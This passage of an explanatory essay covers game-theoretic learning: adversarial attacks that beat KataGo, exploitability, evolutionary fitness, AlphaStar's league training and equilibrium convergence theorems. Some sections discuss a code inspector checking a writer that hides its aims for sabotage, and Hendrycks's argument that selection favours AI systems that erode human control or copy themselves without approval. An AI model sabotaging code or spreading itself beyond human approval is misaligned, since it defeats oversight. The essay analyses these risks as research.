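In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back, but can't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. In the other attacks, the victim still loses a ring of stones, but the size of the ring and the stones inside it vary. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but a program that has learned to handle one may lose to another.

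The arms race also shows that a failed attack can make a defender look safer than it is. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they trained against, but the last attacker beat every defender in the series. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three attackers had got stuck during training. The 4% in the table could have the same explanation.

In each case, defending against an attack that stayed the same took little compute. Most of the compute went into finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much as the defence in the arms race. Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this, since a defender could train against many more attacks if finding them took less compute. Measuring exploitability also means freezing the policy while the attacker learns, and they suggest letting the defender keep learning after deployment.

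### Later evidence

After the vision transformer's losses, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play itself was the cause, because an opponent that thinks the same way gives a program little reason to explore. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack had a 70.44% chance of succeeding against the purely convolutional network and a 23.91% chance against one that combined convolutional and transformer layers. The weakness can evidently arise without self-play, perhaps because such rings are rare in human games too. The mixed network was less vulnerable in those 24 games, but that is little evidence of what an attacker trained against it would find.

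In smaller games, an exact solver can replace the attacker. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular board and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. The Connect Four program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves but made mistakes in all 60 of its games. Some of these may have been harmless, since the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, but the program also repeatedly gave up winning positions. The Chomp program matched the solver on only 47.4% of moves on a 10-by-11 board.

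Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On the 10-by-11 board, the program now played all 60 of its games against itself without a mistake. But it found a correct move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. A program that makes no mistakes against itself can still make them in positions an unfamiliar opponent might lead it into.

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both thought that training with a population of policies might be more robust than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* reports such a comparison for a two-player game. Policies from league training and policy space response oracles, which both use populations, were mostly harder to exploit than a policy trained alone. But given enough training, an attacker won more than half its games against every one of them, so none of the methods had reached an equilibrium. A policy could still be close to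 equilibrium if the attacker won only slightly more than half.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap. Pelrine had beaten an earlier KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so we can't infer from their win rates how the program Shin faced would do against a new attacker.

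### What a bound would be worth for alignment

Exploitability measures how much a player can lose under the game's scoring rules. KataGo's early passes lost only under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues' attacker similarly beat their Go program by reaching final positions that people would have counted as wins for the program. In debate, the score is the judge's verdict. A debater with zero exploitability might be honest, or it might have found a persuasive tactic that no opponent can counter.

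Researchers have no agreed counterpart to exploitability outside zero-sum games. A general-sum game may not have a single value to measure losses against, and an opponent can hurt a policy in ways that also hurt itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an attacker in a coin-collecting game that was trained to minimise the other agent's reward. The attacker collected no coins, so every policy it met scored zero, whether good or bad.

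The paper proposes attackers that must play in a way that would make sense with some partner. One such attacker cut the reward of a self-play policy from 240 to 4.6, because the policy assumed that agents always pass each other clockwise. This result is more informative than the sabotage, but it depends on which partners count as sensible.

Exploitability also doesn't measure what a policy aims at. Suppose two chess programs choose the same move in every position, one because it aims to win and the other because it aims for reward. They are equally exploitable, because exploitability depends only on their moves. But they might behave very differently if someone offered them reward for losing.

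A defender of exploitability can reply that its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the players' aims. If a policy has an exploitability of at most ε, its average result is never more than ε below the value of the game, whatever either player's aims are. Suppose one program writes code and another inspects it for sabotage, and we score the sabotage that gets through as the writer's gain and the inspector's loss. A bound on the inspector's exploitability then limits the damage from any writer, including one that hides its aims, without a theory of what aims training produces. Such a bound could also support the first claim in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, since two debaters with low exploitability are by definition close to an equilibrium, however they were trained.

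I find this reply convincing for the inspector, but it matters whose policy the bound covers. In a two-player constant-sum game, a player's POWER is the value of the game to that player plus the opponent's exploitability. If people are playing against an AI system whose goals oppose theirs, low exploitability in the system means that they can do little better than the value of the game, which may itself be bad for them. Pelrine was able to beat KataGo because KataGo had a weakness he could exploit.

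The larger difficulty is that the reply needs an upper bound on exploitability, while a trained attacker gives only a lower bound. Researchers could calculate the upper bound for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, but Go is too large for that, and debates between language models are larger still. Developers can report how much compute they spent on failed attacks, but that doesn't rule out a successful one. In Go, the defender trained through nine rounds of the arms race beat all eight earlier attackers, yet a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.

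## The case for population-relative fitness

A policy's exploitability depends on the best opponent it could meet, but training responds only to the opponents it does meet, which is how KataGo kept its weakness. A policy's fitness, meaning how well it scores against the current population, may better predict what training produces. Fitness is closer to what an update responds to, and it also makes sense in general-sum games, but it changes whenever the population does.

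### Growth in proportion to success

Suppose policy j makes up a share xⱼ of a population, and u(i, j) is what policy i earns on average against policy j. The population-relative fitness of policy i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ u(i, j)

Evolutionary game theory describes how the shares change with the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here f̄ is the average fitness, Σᵢ xᵢ fᵢ. A policy's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. A policy that is absent stays absent, however well it would have done.

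The replicator equation was meant for organisms, but it also describes some learners, with action probabilities in place of population shares. The low-regret rule that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff follows this equation when the steps are very small. With two actions, plain policy-gradient updates move the probabilities in the same direction, but a rare action gains probability more slowly.

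Rock-paper-scissors shows how much fitness depends on the population.

| Rock, paper and scissors in the population | Rock's fitness | Paper's fitness | Scissors' fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 70% | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

Rock has the highest fitness in the first population and the lowest in the second, although the policy is the same. Average fitness is 0 in both, as it is in every population playing a symmetric zero-sum game. It would still be 0 if every player became much more skilled, so average fitness can't measure progress in such games. Under the replicator equation, the shares of rock, paper and scissors rise and fall in turn and keep returning to where they started.

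### Policies that resist invaders

Some populations do resist change. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as a policy p that meets one of two conditions against every other policy q:

u(p, p) > u(q, p), or

u(p, p) = u(q, p) and u(p, q) > u(q, q)

A few newcomers playing q will mostly meet p, so they die out if they do worse against p than p does against itself. If they do equally well, whether they spread depends on the rare games against other newcomers.

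Every evolutionarily stable strategy is in Nash equilibrium with itself, but the reverse is false. In the coordination game, both conventions are stable, but tossing a coin, which is also an equilibrium, isn't. A newcomer who always plays A earns 5 against the coin-tossers, as they do against each other, but 10 against another newcomer, where a coin-tosser would earn 5. In rock-paper-scissors, a newcomer who always plays rock earns 0 against the equilibrium policy and 0 against itself. The equilibrium policy earns the same in both cases, so selection doesn't remove the newcomer. Since that policy is the game's only equilibrium, rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

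Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, prefer the term "evolutionarily steady" strategy, because the definition doesn't guarantee that evolution will reach one. To find one, they explain, a biologist usually works out the best trait for every possible environment and the environment that each trait creates once it is common, then looks for a trait that is best in the environment it creates. They add that a prediction also requires evolution to reach this trait from a reasonably large set of starting points.

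### Selection that lowers the average

Suppose a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 5 against a cooperator, who earns 0. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each.

| Cooperators in the population | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

Defectors always do better than cooperators, so they spread until nobody cooperates, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1. Defectors also end up worse off, because they now earn 1 instead of the 4.6 they earned when they were rare.

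In games where both players always receive the same payoff, selection instead raises average fitness, at a rate equal to twice the variance in fitness. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some policies do better than others. If 60% of the population in the coordination game plays A, the average is 5.2, and it climbs to 10 as A takes over.

### When selection still maximises something

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out when selection maximises some function of a trait even though fitness depends on the environment. They write ρ(X, E) for the long-run growth rate of a type X in an environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual, including the rest of the population. Selection maximises a function of the type if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

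sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

One number for the type and one for the environment must be enough to determine whether the type grows.

This condition is sufficient because it ensures that every successful invasion raises ψ. An established type X neither grows nor shrinks in the environment E it creates, so φ(E) = −ψ(X). A newcomer Y can invade only if ψ(Y) + φ(E) is positive, which means ψ(Y) must be greater than ψ(X).

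The same argument shows that every invasion lowers φ, so the environment keeps getting worse for everyone. *Derivation of the “ecological” necessary and sufficient conditions* calls this the "Verelendungsprincip", or principle of immiseration. For example, suppose each type needs a certain level of food to survive, and an established type eats until only that level is left. A type that can live on less will always take over. Selection then minimises both the amount of food a type needs and the amount available.

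We can apply this condition to the games above by treating a newcomer's payoff minus the established policy's payoff as its growth rate. In rock-paper-scissors, rock invades scissors, scissors invades paper and paper invades rock. A function ψ that rose with every invasion would have to be higher for rock than for scissors, for scissors than for paper, and for paper than for rock, which is impossible. The coordination game has no such function either, because neither convention can invade the other, so ψ would have to be higher for A than for B and also higher for B than for A. Average fitness rises in that game, but the starting population determines which convention wins.

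The Prisoner's Dilemma does have such a function. If the established policy cooperates with probability q and a newcomer with probability q′, the newcomer's advantage is (q − q′)(1 + q), which is positive whenever the newcomer defects more often. Selection therefore maximises the probability of defecting, so training in this game does optimise something, but not reward.

Metz and colleagues give an even stricter condition for selection to maximise the growth rate itself. The growth rate in any environment must be an increasing function of the growth rate in one fixed reference environment. The equivalent for self-play would be a set of test opponents such that any policy that does better against them also does better against every population it might meet. Without such a set, we can't tell from a rising score against fixed opponents what training is maximising.

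Gyllenberg and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation models, which ignore how fitness depends on the population, seem to work rather well, but point out that researchers have tested them only under restricted conditions. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that, according to several recent works, evolution rarely optimises populations or ecosystems. For AI training, this suggests that "training optimises win rate" may be a fair summary within one family of chess programs, where the stronger program usually beats the weaker one, but may stop being accurate once a different kind of opponent appears.

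### Ratings when policies beat each other in a cycle

Researchers often measure progress in self-play with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. The system gives each player a number R and predicts that A's average score against B, counting a draw as half a win, will be

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 76%. Like a reward model's scores, Elo ratings put everyone in a single order, so they can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

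Ratings also depend on who is playing. They settle when each player's predicted score against the population equals its actual score. In the population with 10% rock, 20% paper and 70% scissors, rock settles about 170 points above scissors, and scissors about 320 points above paper. These ratings imply that rock scores about 95% against paper, although rock loses every game between them. If paper and scissors swap shares, rock drops to the bottom, about 170 points below paper. A player could therefore gain hundreds of points without learning anything, because more opponents that it beats joined the population.

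### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known attempt to deal with such cycles by designing the population. It plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing everything the opponent does. DeepMind presented the program to the public in *AlphaStar* (2019), and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They found that plain self-play learns quickly but can cycle through strategies indefinitely. If strategy B beats A, training replaces A with B, and then replaces B with a strategy C that beats it. Once agents no longer need to beat A, A may become the best reply again.

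Their answer was a league of learners with different jobs:

- Main agents, which the researchers intended to use against people, trained against themselves and against past players from the whole league.
- Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

Both kinds of exploiter periodically went back to their starting point, a network that imitated human players. Their purpose was to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix, so they didn't have to be good all-round players. The league had twelve learners, and over 44 days they added almost 900 frozen copies of themselves to the pool of opponents.

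Main agents played more often against past opponents they were less likely to beat, rather than simply trying to maximise their average win rate. When a main agent drew a past opponent, it chose each one with probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time appears seven times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a policy with a high average may still be easy to exploit. An agent that beats 899 opponents and always loses to the 900th has an average win rate of 99.9%, so the weakness barely lowers its average. To predict what the league selects, we would therefore need to know how it matches opponents as well as who is in it.

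The researchers compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setup with one map, one of the game's three races, and no exploiters. They also recorded how each agent did against the earlier version of itself that beat it most often.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the hardest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| The current version | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | About 70% |
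| Half current, half past, favouring the hardest | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play was rated only 21 points below the mixed method, which corresponds to an expected score of 47% against it. But the self-play agent lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version of itself, which the rating didn't show. Adding exploiters made a larger difference to the rating, with main exploiters raising it from 1540 to 1693 and league exploiters raising it further to 1824. The same additions raised a measure that compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

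The final program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that the games behind this ranking didn't directly measure how well people could exploit the program if they played it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses, so the original exploiters had probably missed some.

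Human play also shaped fitness in the league. Every learner began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and training penalised it for departing too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues did this partly because a learner that fights well on the ground is very unlikely to discover air combat by chance, since its first attempts would lose. As in the replicator equation, selection could only spread strategies that were already present or that the learners could find.

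### Games shaped like spinning tops

The league encountered cycles but didn't get stuck in them. Its equilibrium mixture at each point consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests that newer players really were better. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling at that level. The best players are at the narrow tip and players who try to lose are at the bottom. The wide middle contains many styles of play that beat each other in cycles.

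"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long games contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player uses its opening moves to signal an identification number, while either side can still win. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a shared table that assigns a winner, and the other player loses on purpose. Any table will work, including one in which thousands of players form a single cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such players, and Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play this way on purpose, and these strategies belong at the middle skill levels of the spinning top, because their players are trying neither to win nor to lose.

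The proof doesn't establish the shape, so Czarnecki and colleagues tested it on nine games, mostly with search programs of varying strength, about 1,000 per game. They found the Nash equilibrium among the programs, set aside all the programs in it as the first layer, and repeated this with the rest. In a large layer, many programs of similar strength counter one another. In all the tested games that people play, the layers were largest at middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The pattern doesn't hold in some games that theorists study, such as Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields. Its layers keep growing as play improves.

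Whether population-relative fitness measures progress depends on which styles the population contains. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains an entire layer, any policy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. If some styles are missing, a policy can beat the whole population and still be no better. In experiments, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest policy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, nearly all reached the strongest policy. A population of one was enough in a game without cycles, but no size was large enough in the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles.

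Developers can't easily tell whether a population is large enough, because measuring the layers of strategies it has to cover would mean searching the whole game. KataGo's defeat by an attacker that loses to amateurs doesn't refute the spinning-top account. The layers get smaller as play approaches perfection, but KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against people suggest.

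### Copies that share a risk

Selection can also favour a mixture of behaviours when there are no opponents. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a "lineage" of copies of one AI agent. In every generation, each copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and within a generation it rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear.

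If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the environment rewards it with probability p, and each rewarded copy produces m new ones, the long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Suppose the environment rewards copies that choose the task in four generations out of five, and copies that don't in the rest. Each rewarded copy produces two copies, and unrewarded copies produce none. If f is the fraction of copies that choose the task and p is the probability that the task is rewarded, the lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when f = p. In this example, the lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task.

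| Copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Size after five generations, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

A copy in the fastest-growing lineage earns a reward only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task. But a lineage whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average.

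This result concerns shared risk, not opponents, because the environment's rewards don't depend on what any copy does and no lineage affects another. If each copy faced its own independent risk, the best policy would be to always choose the task. If all the copies share the same risk half the time, the best policy is to choose it 88% of the time. Selection in this model maximises the lineage's growth rate, which means giving up some of each copy's expected reward.

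How far this applies to AI training depends on the method. It fits a process that keeps the instances that earned rewards and discards the rest, provided they all face the same uncertainty. Policy-gradient training usually averages rewards over many attempts to update a single set of weights, and one bad round doesn't eliminate the policy, so it would favour the 80% success rate. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks but don't claim the results establish how deployed language models behave.

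### Does competition select selfish systems?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies evolutionary reasoning to the future of AI as a whole in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises the argument, which starts from the claim that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. As people hand over more work to AI, competing systems may form an ecosystem that is hard to control, and selection often favours selfish traits.

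A trait is "selfish" here if it expands the influence of AI systems at humans' expense, whether or not those systems have selfish aims. An AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret counts as selfish, because it reduces human control. The claim is about which systems spread, so it could be true even if none of them wanted influence.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that selection can make everyone worse off, but this depends on the payoffs, and competition alone doesn't guarantee that selfish behaviour will win. Suppose the same two players meet for ten rounds, and some policies cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. Two copiers earn 30 each. A defector earns 14 against a copier, who gets 9, and two defectors earn 10 each. Copiers do better than defectors once they exceed about 6% of the population. But unconditional cooperators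 do just as well among copiers and can become common by chance, which gives defectors another chance to spread.

Critics also question whether the selection will be natural. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as docility. As long as people decide which systems to copy, they can select for obedience in much the same way. The model of Brennan and colleagues partly supports this argument. The fastest-growing lineage never puts completing the task ahead of following the rule in situations where people never reward doing so. But the lineage adapts to what people reward, which may differ from what they ought to reward. Brennan and colleagues warn that a badly designed environment can teach undesirable behaviour just as effectively.

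Competition between companies weakens the comparison with domestication. A company that rejects a more capable but less interpretable system may lose customers to one that accepts it, even if both would prefer that neither used it. The companies selecting the systems would then be in a Prisoner's Dilemma themselves. Hendrycks's conclusion is most plausible under such competition, or if AI systems could copy themselves without human approval, which Boudry and Friederich also consider dangerous. It is much less plausible where regulators or customers can reliably detect and penalise a loss of human control, because selfish systems would then leave fewer copies.

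## Whether learning reaches an equilibrium

Whether learning converges matters more to someone who predicts behavior from a game's equilibria than to someone who measures exploitability or fitness, because both can be measured without convergence. If a deployed policy never came near an equilibrium, the game's equilibria are little help in predicting what it will do.

### Circling an equilibrium

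Suppose one player chooses a number x to make the product xy as large as possible, and the other chooses a number y to make it as small as possible. Either number can be negative. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because if either number were anything else, the other player would want to keep moving without limit. If both players continuously follow their own gradients, then

dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x

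The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at a rate of 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

A computer has to move in steps. If both players take a step of size η at the same time, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx, and

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by the square root of 1.01, so after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as at the start. Smaller steps slow this spiral but don't reverse it. Even with a step size of 1/n at the nth step, which meets the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, the distance grows to about 1.9 times its starting value and then levels off, while the players keep circling more and more slowly.

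Average play approaches the equilibrium although actual play doesn't, which is a simple case of the regret guarantee. Because dy/dt = −x, the average of x up to time T is (y(0) − y(T))/T. On a circle y stays bounded, so this average shrinks to zero as T grows, and so does the average of y. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of results showing that guarantees about average play can hold even when play itself is periodic or chaotic.

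Developers usually deploy the last policy, which in this game is no closer to equilibrium than the first. Some instead deploy a moving average of the network's parameters that gives recent values more weight. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game by plain policy-gradient self-play and found that this average was consistently stronger than the latest parameters. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

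In the xy game, a moving average that reaches back about one and a half cycles would stay a tenth as far from the equilibrium as the players do. But averaging a network's parameters isn't the same as averaging its policies, so the regret guarantee doesn't cover parameter averaging. It may also help by smoothing out noise.

Cycling doesn't depend on the unlimited range of x and y. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) applied a learning model that includes many standard rules as special cases to every kind of game with two players and two actions each. Without ties, the payoffs the players compare can be ordered in 16 ways. In 12 of them, at least one player has a dominant action, and fast learners settle close to the equilibrium. In two, the players want to coordinate, and fast learners settle on one of the two conventions. In the other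 two, the best responses form a cycle, as in matching pennies, and fast learners commonly cycle or behave chaotically.

Learners that respond only weakly to payoffs settle on a mixture of actions, but it may be far from any Nash equilibrium. So the fact that training has stopped changing a policy does not show that the learners have reached an equilibrium.

Pangallo and colleagues argue that cycles need not die out, even though a player who notices the pattern can exploit it. Forecasting takes effort, they reply, and several forecasters who interact can produce complicated behaviour of their own.

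### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even if one learning rule cycles, a better rule might converge. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study "uncoupled" rules, in which a player's adjustment can depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no such rule is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

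One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 scores 1 point for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

Now suppose that player 3 earns 1.04 instead of 1 for playing heads against tails. In the new equilibrium, player 1 must play heads about 51% of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, while the others still play heads half the time. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 51% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same argument works for any percentage near 50 and for each player, so when the other two are at equilibrium, the rule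 doesn't move a player back to 50%. The eigenvalues that describe small movements around the equilibrium therefore add up to zero, but the kind of stability Hart and Mas-Colell require needs all of them to have negative real parts.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that respond only to the current strategies, but it doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games or potential games (described below), where a player's own payoffs carry information about the other's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general. Milionis and colleagues note that *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) describes a randomised uncoupled rule that converges to approximate equilibria.

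A developer who trains all the agents knows every reward function and can use a coupled rule, so in principle the theorem is not an obstacle. The theorem is more relevant to systems from different companies that keep learning from their interactions with one another, because each company doesn't know what the others reward.

Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. They prove that for some games no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. Their example is a game with two players and three actions each, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. A continuous rule can't draw the whole space of strategies onto the loop, because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. A rubber sheet can't shrink onto its own rim without tearing for roughly the same reason.

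This result depends on a strong notion of convergence. A point is "chain recurrent" if players can return to it by following the rule and making arbitrarily small jumps. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent points to be exactly the Nash equilibria. This excludes some rules that converge in the everyday sense, such as moving straight toward one chosen equilibrium. If players following such a rule also stop at any other equilibrium they reach, those who start near one part of the loop of equilibria may stop at another part. Small jumps along the loop could then carry them back to their starting point, making it chain recurrent even though it is not an equilibrium.

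The game is also degenerate, which for two players means that some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions it mixes. Almost all games with independently chosen payoffs are non-degenerate, and Milionis and colleagues show that in non-degenerate games, moving straight toward an equilibrium meets even their strong definition. If the target is instead the set of approximate equilibria, the impossibility extends to a range of nearby games, most of them non-degenerate, which partly answers the objection that their example is exceptional.

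Degeneracy is also common in games with several moves. In the stop-or-continue game described earlier, both of the second player's plans are best responses to stopping, so the game is degenerate. The loop does not occur in two-player zero-sum games, but for a different reason. Any mixture of two equilibrium policies is itself an equilibrium policy, so the set of equilibria has no holes.

To head straight for an equilibrium, someone has to find it first. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that every convergent rule has a drawback of this kind. They call a rule "locally tractable" if a computer can work out each step in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, no matter how many steps the rule takes. They conjecture that if a locally tractable rule converged in every game, then P = PPAD, which would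 mean that Nash equilibria can be found efficiently. Decades of research have not produced an efficient algorithm for finding them.

They prove this for the straight-line rule by showing that anyone who could compute a single step could extend it into a line and search that line for an equilibrium in polynomial time. They also prove that a locally tractable rule can't have an easily computed measure of progress, a number that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

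The general conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues give reasons to think that the usual style of proof won't settle it. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns rules that have to work in every game, while a developer needs only a rule that works in a particular game.

### Local equilibria in neural networks

The theorems so far apply to players who adjust the probabilities of a fixed list of actions. A neural network's payoff depends on its parameters in a more complicated way, and a Nash equilibrium in the parameters may not exist. Researchers therefore often look for a local equilibrium, where, to a first approximation, no player can gain by slightly changing its own parameters.

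Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, show that even zero-sum games can have a loop of local equilibria. In their main example, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are quadratic. The local equilibria are a loop of six edges and one isolated point. They prove that no continuous, deterministic rule can both stay put at every local equilibrium and draw all starting points to the whole set in a stable way. The theorem covers gradient methods with momentum, with changing step sizes, and with a look-ahead step. It leaves out

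- randomised methods,
- discontinuous methods,
- methods that converge to one selected local equilibrium, and
- methods that keep moving along the set of local equilibria.

Self-play normally estimates its gradients from randomly sampled games, so strictly speaking it falls under the first exception.

The example also shows that the theorem implies little about cycling. The first player's payoff is a function φ of its own three numbers plus a term that gives the second player a reason to copy those numbers. φ alone has its maximum at every point of the loop, and a single learner that follows its gradient reaches this maximum from almost every starting point. The isolated point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but φ is not at its maximum. A learner that starts close enough to the saddle can take arbitrarily long to reach the loop, which counts as a failure to converge in the theorem.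 Soleymani and colleagues point out that the barrier arises in optimisation by a single learner. So the theorem rules out a universal proof of stable convergence to all local equilibria, but it doesn't predict that two networks in self-play will cycle.

### Games in which learning settles

A potential game has a single function Φ of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If players move one at a time, and each changes its action only to raise its own payoff, Φ rises with every change. In a finite game Φ can't rise forever, so the changes must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

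When all players share one reward, that reward is Φ. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game. With the payoffs used at the start, we can set Φ to 0 when both players cooperate, 1 when one defects and 3 when both do. Learning is therefore certain to converge to mutual defection, although both players would get higher rewards if they both cooperated.

Players who all change their actions at once can fail to reach an equilibrium even in easy games. If two agents in the coordination game hold different conventions and both switch, they still disagree, and they can go on swapping forever. The remedy is inertia, where each dissatisfied player sometimes keeps its current action. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) explains that improvement with random inertia is guaranteed to converge in exactly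 the "weakly acyclic" games, where some path of improvements leads from every starting point to an equilibrium in which no player randomises. The paper gives an example of a game outside this class, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

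Top and Left form an equilibrium that is far better for both players than any other cell. But if they start at Middle and Centre, the column player gains by moving to Right, the row player then gains by moving to Bottom, and by continuing to make such improvements they cycle through the four lower-right cells forever.

Yongacoglu and colleagues solve this by letting a dissatisfied player try any action, including bad ones, while a satisfied player keeps its current action. The column player may then try Left, after which the row player can gain by moving to Top. The players can find the equilibrium because they sometimes try actions that look like mistakes.

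### Making the last policy converge

In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to the learning rule can stop the cycling. Suppose each player in the xy game pays a penalty for moving away from zero, so that the first maximises xy − τx²/2 and the second minimises xy + τy²/2. A simultaneous step of size η now multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − ητ)² + η²

This is below 1 whenever η is less than 2τ/(1 + τ²). For players who start at a distance of 1, the results after 100 steps are as follows.

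| Step size η | Penalty τ | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.58 |

The penalty turns the outward spiral into an inward one, but only if the steps are small enough for the strength of the penalty.

A penalty normally changes the equilibrium as well. In this example it doesn't, because it pulls the players towards zero, where the equilibrium already was. If it pulled them towards a reference point one unit away, they would settle about 0.1 from the true equilibrium when τ is 0.1. A training program can correct this error by weakening the penalty over time. It can also move the reference point to where the players settled and start again, which in this example cuts the remaining error by a factor of ten each round.

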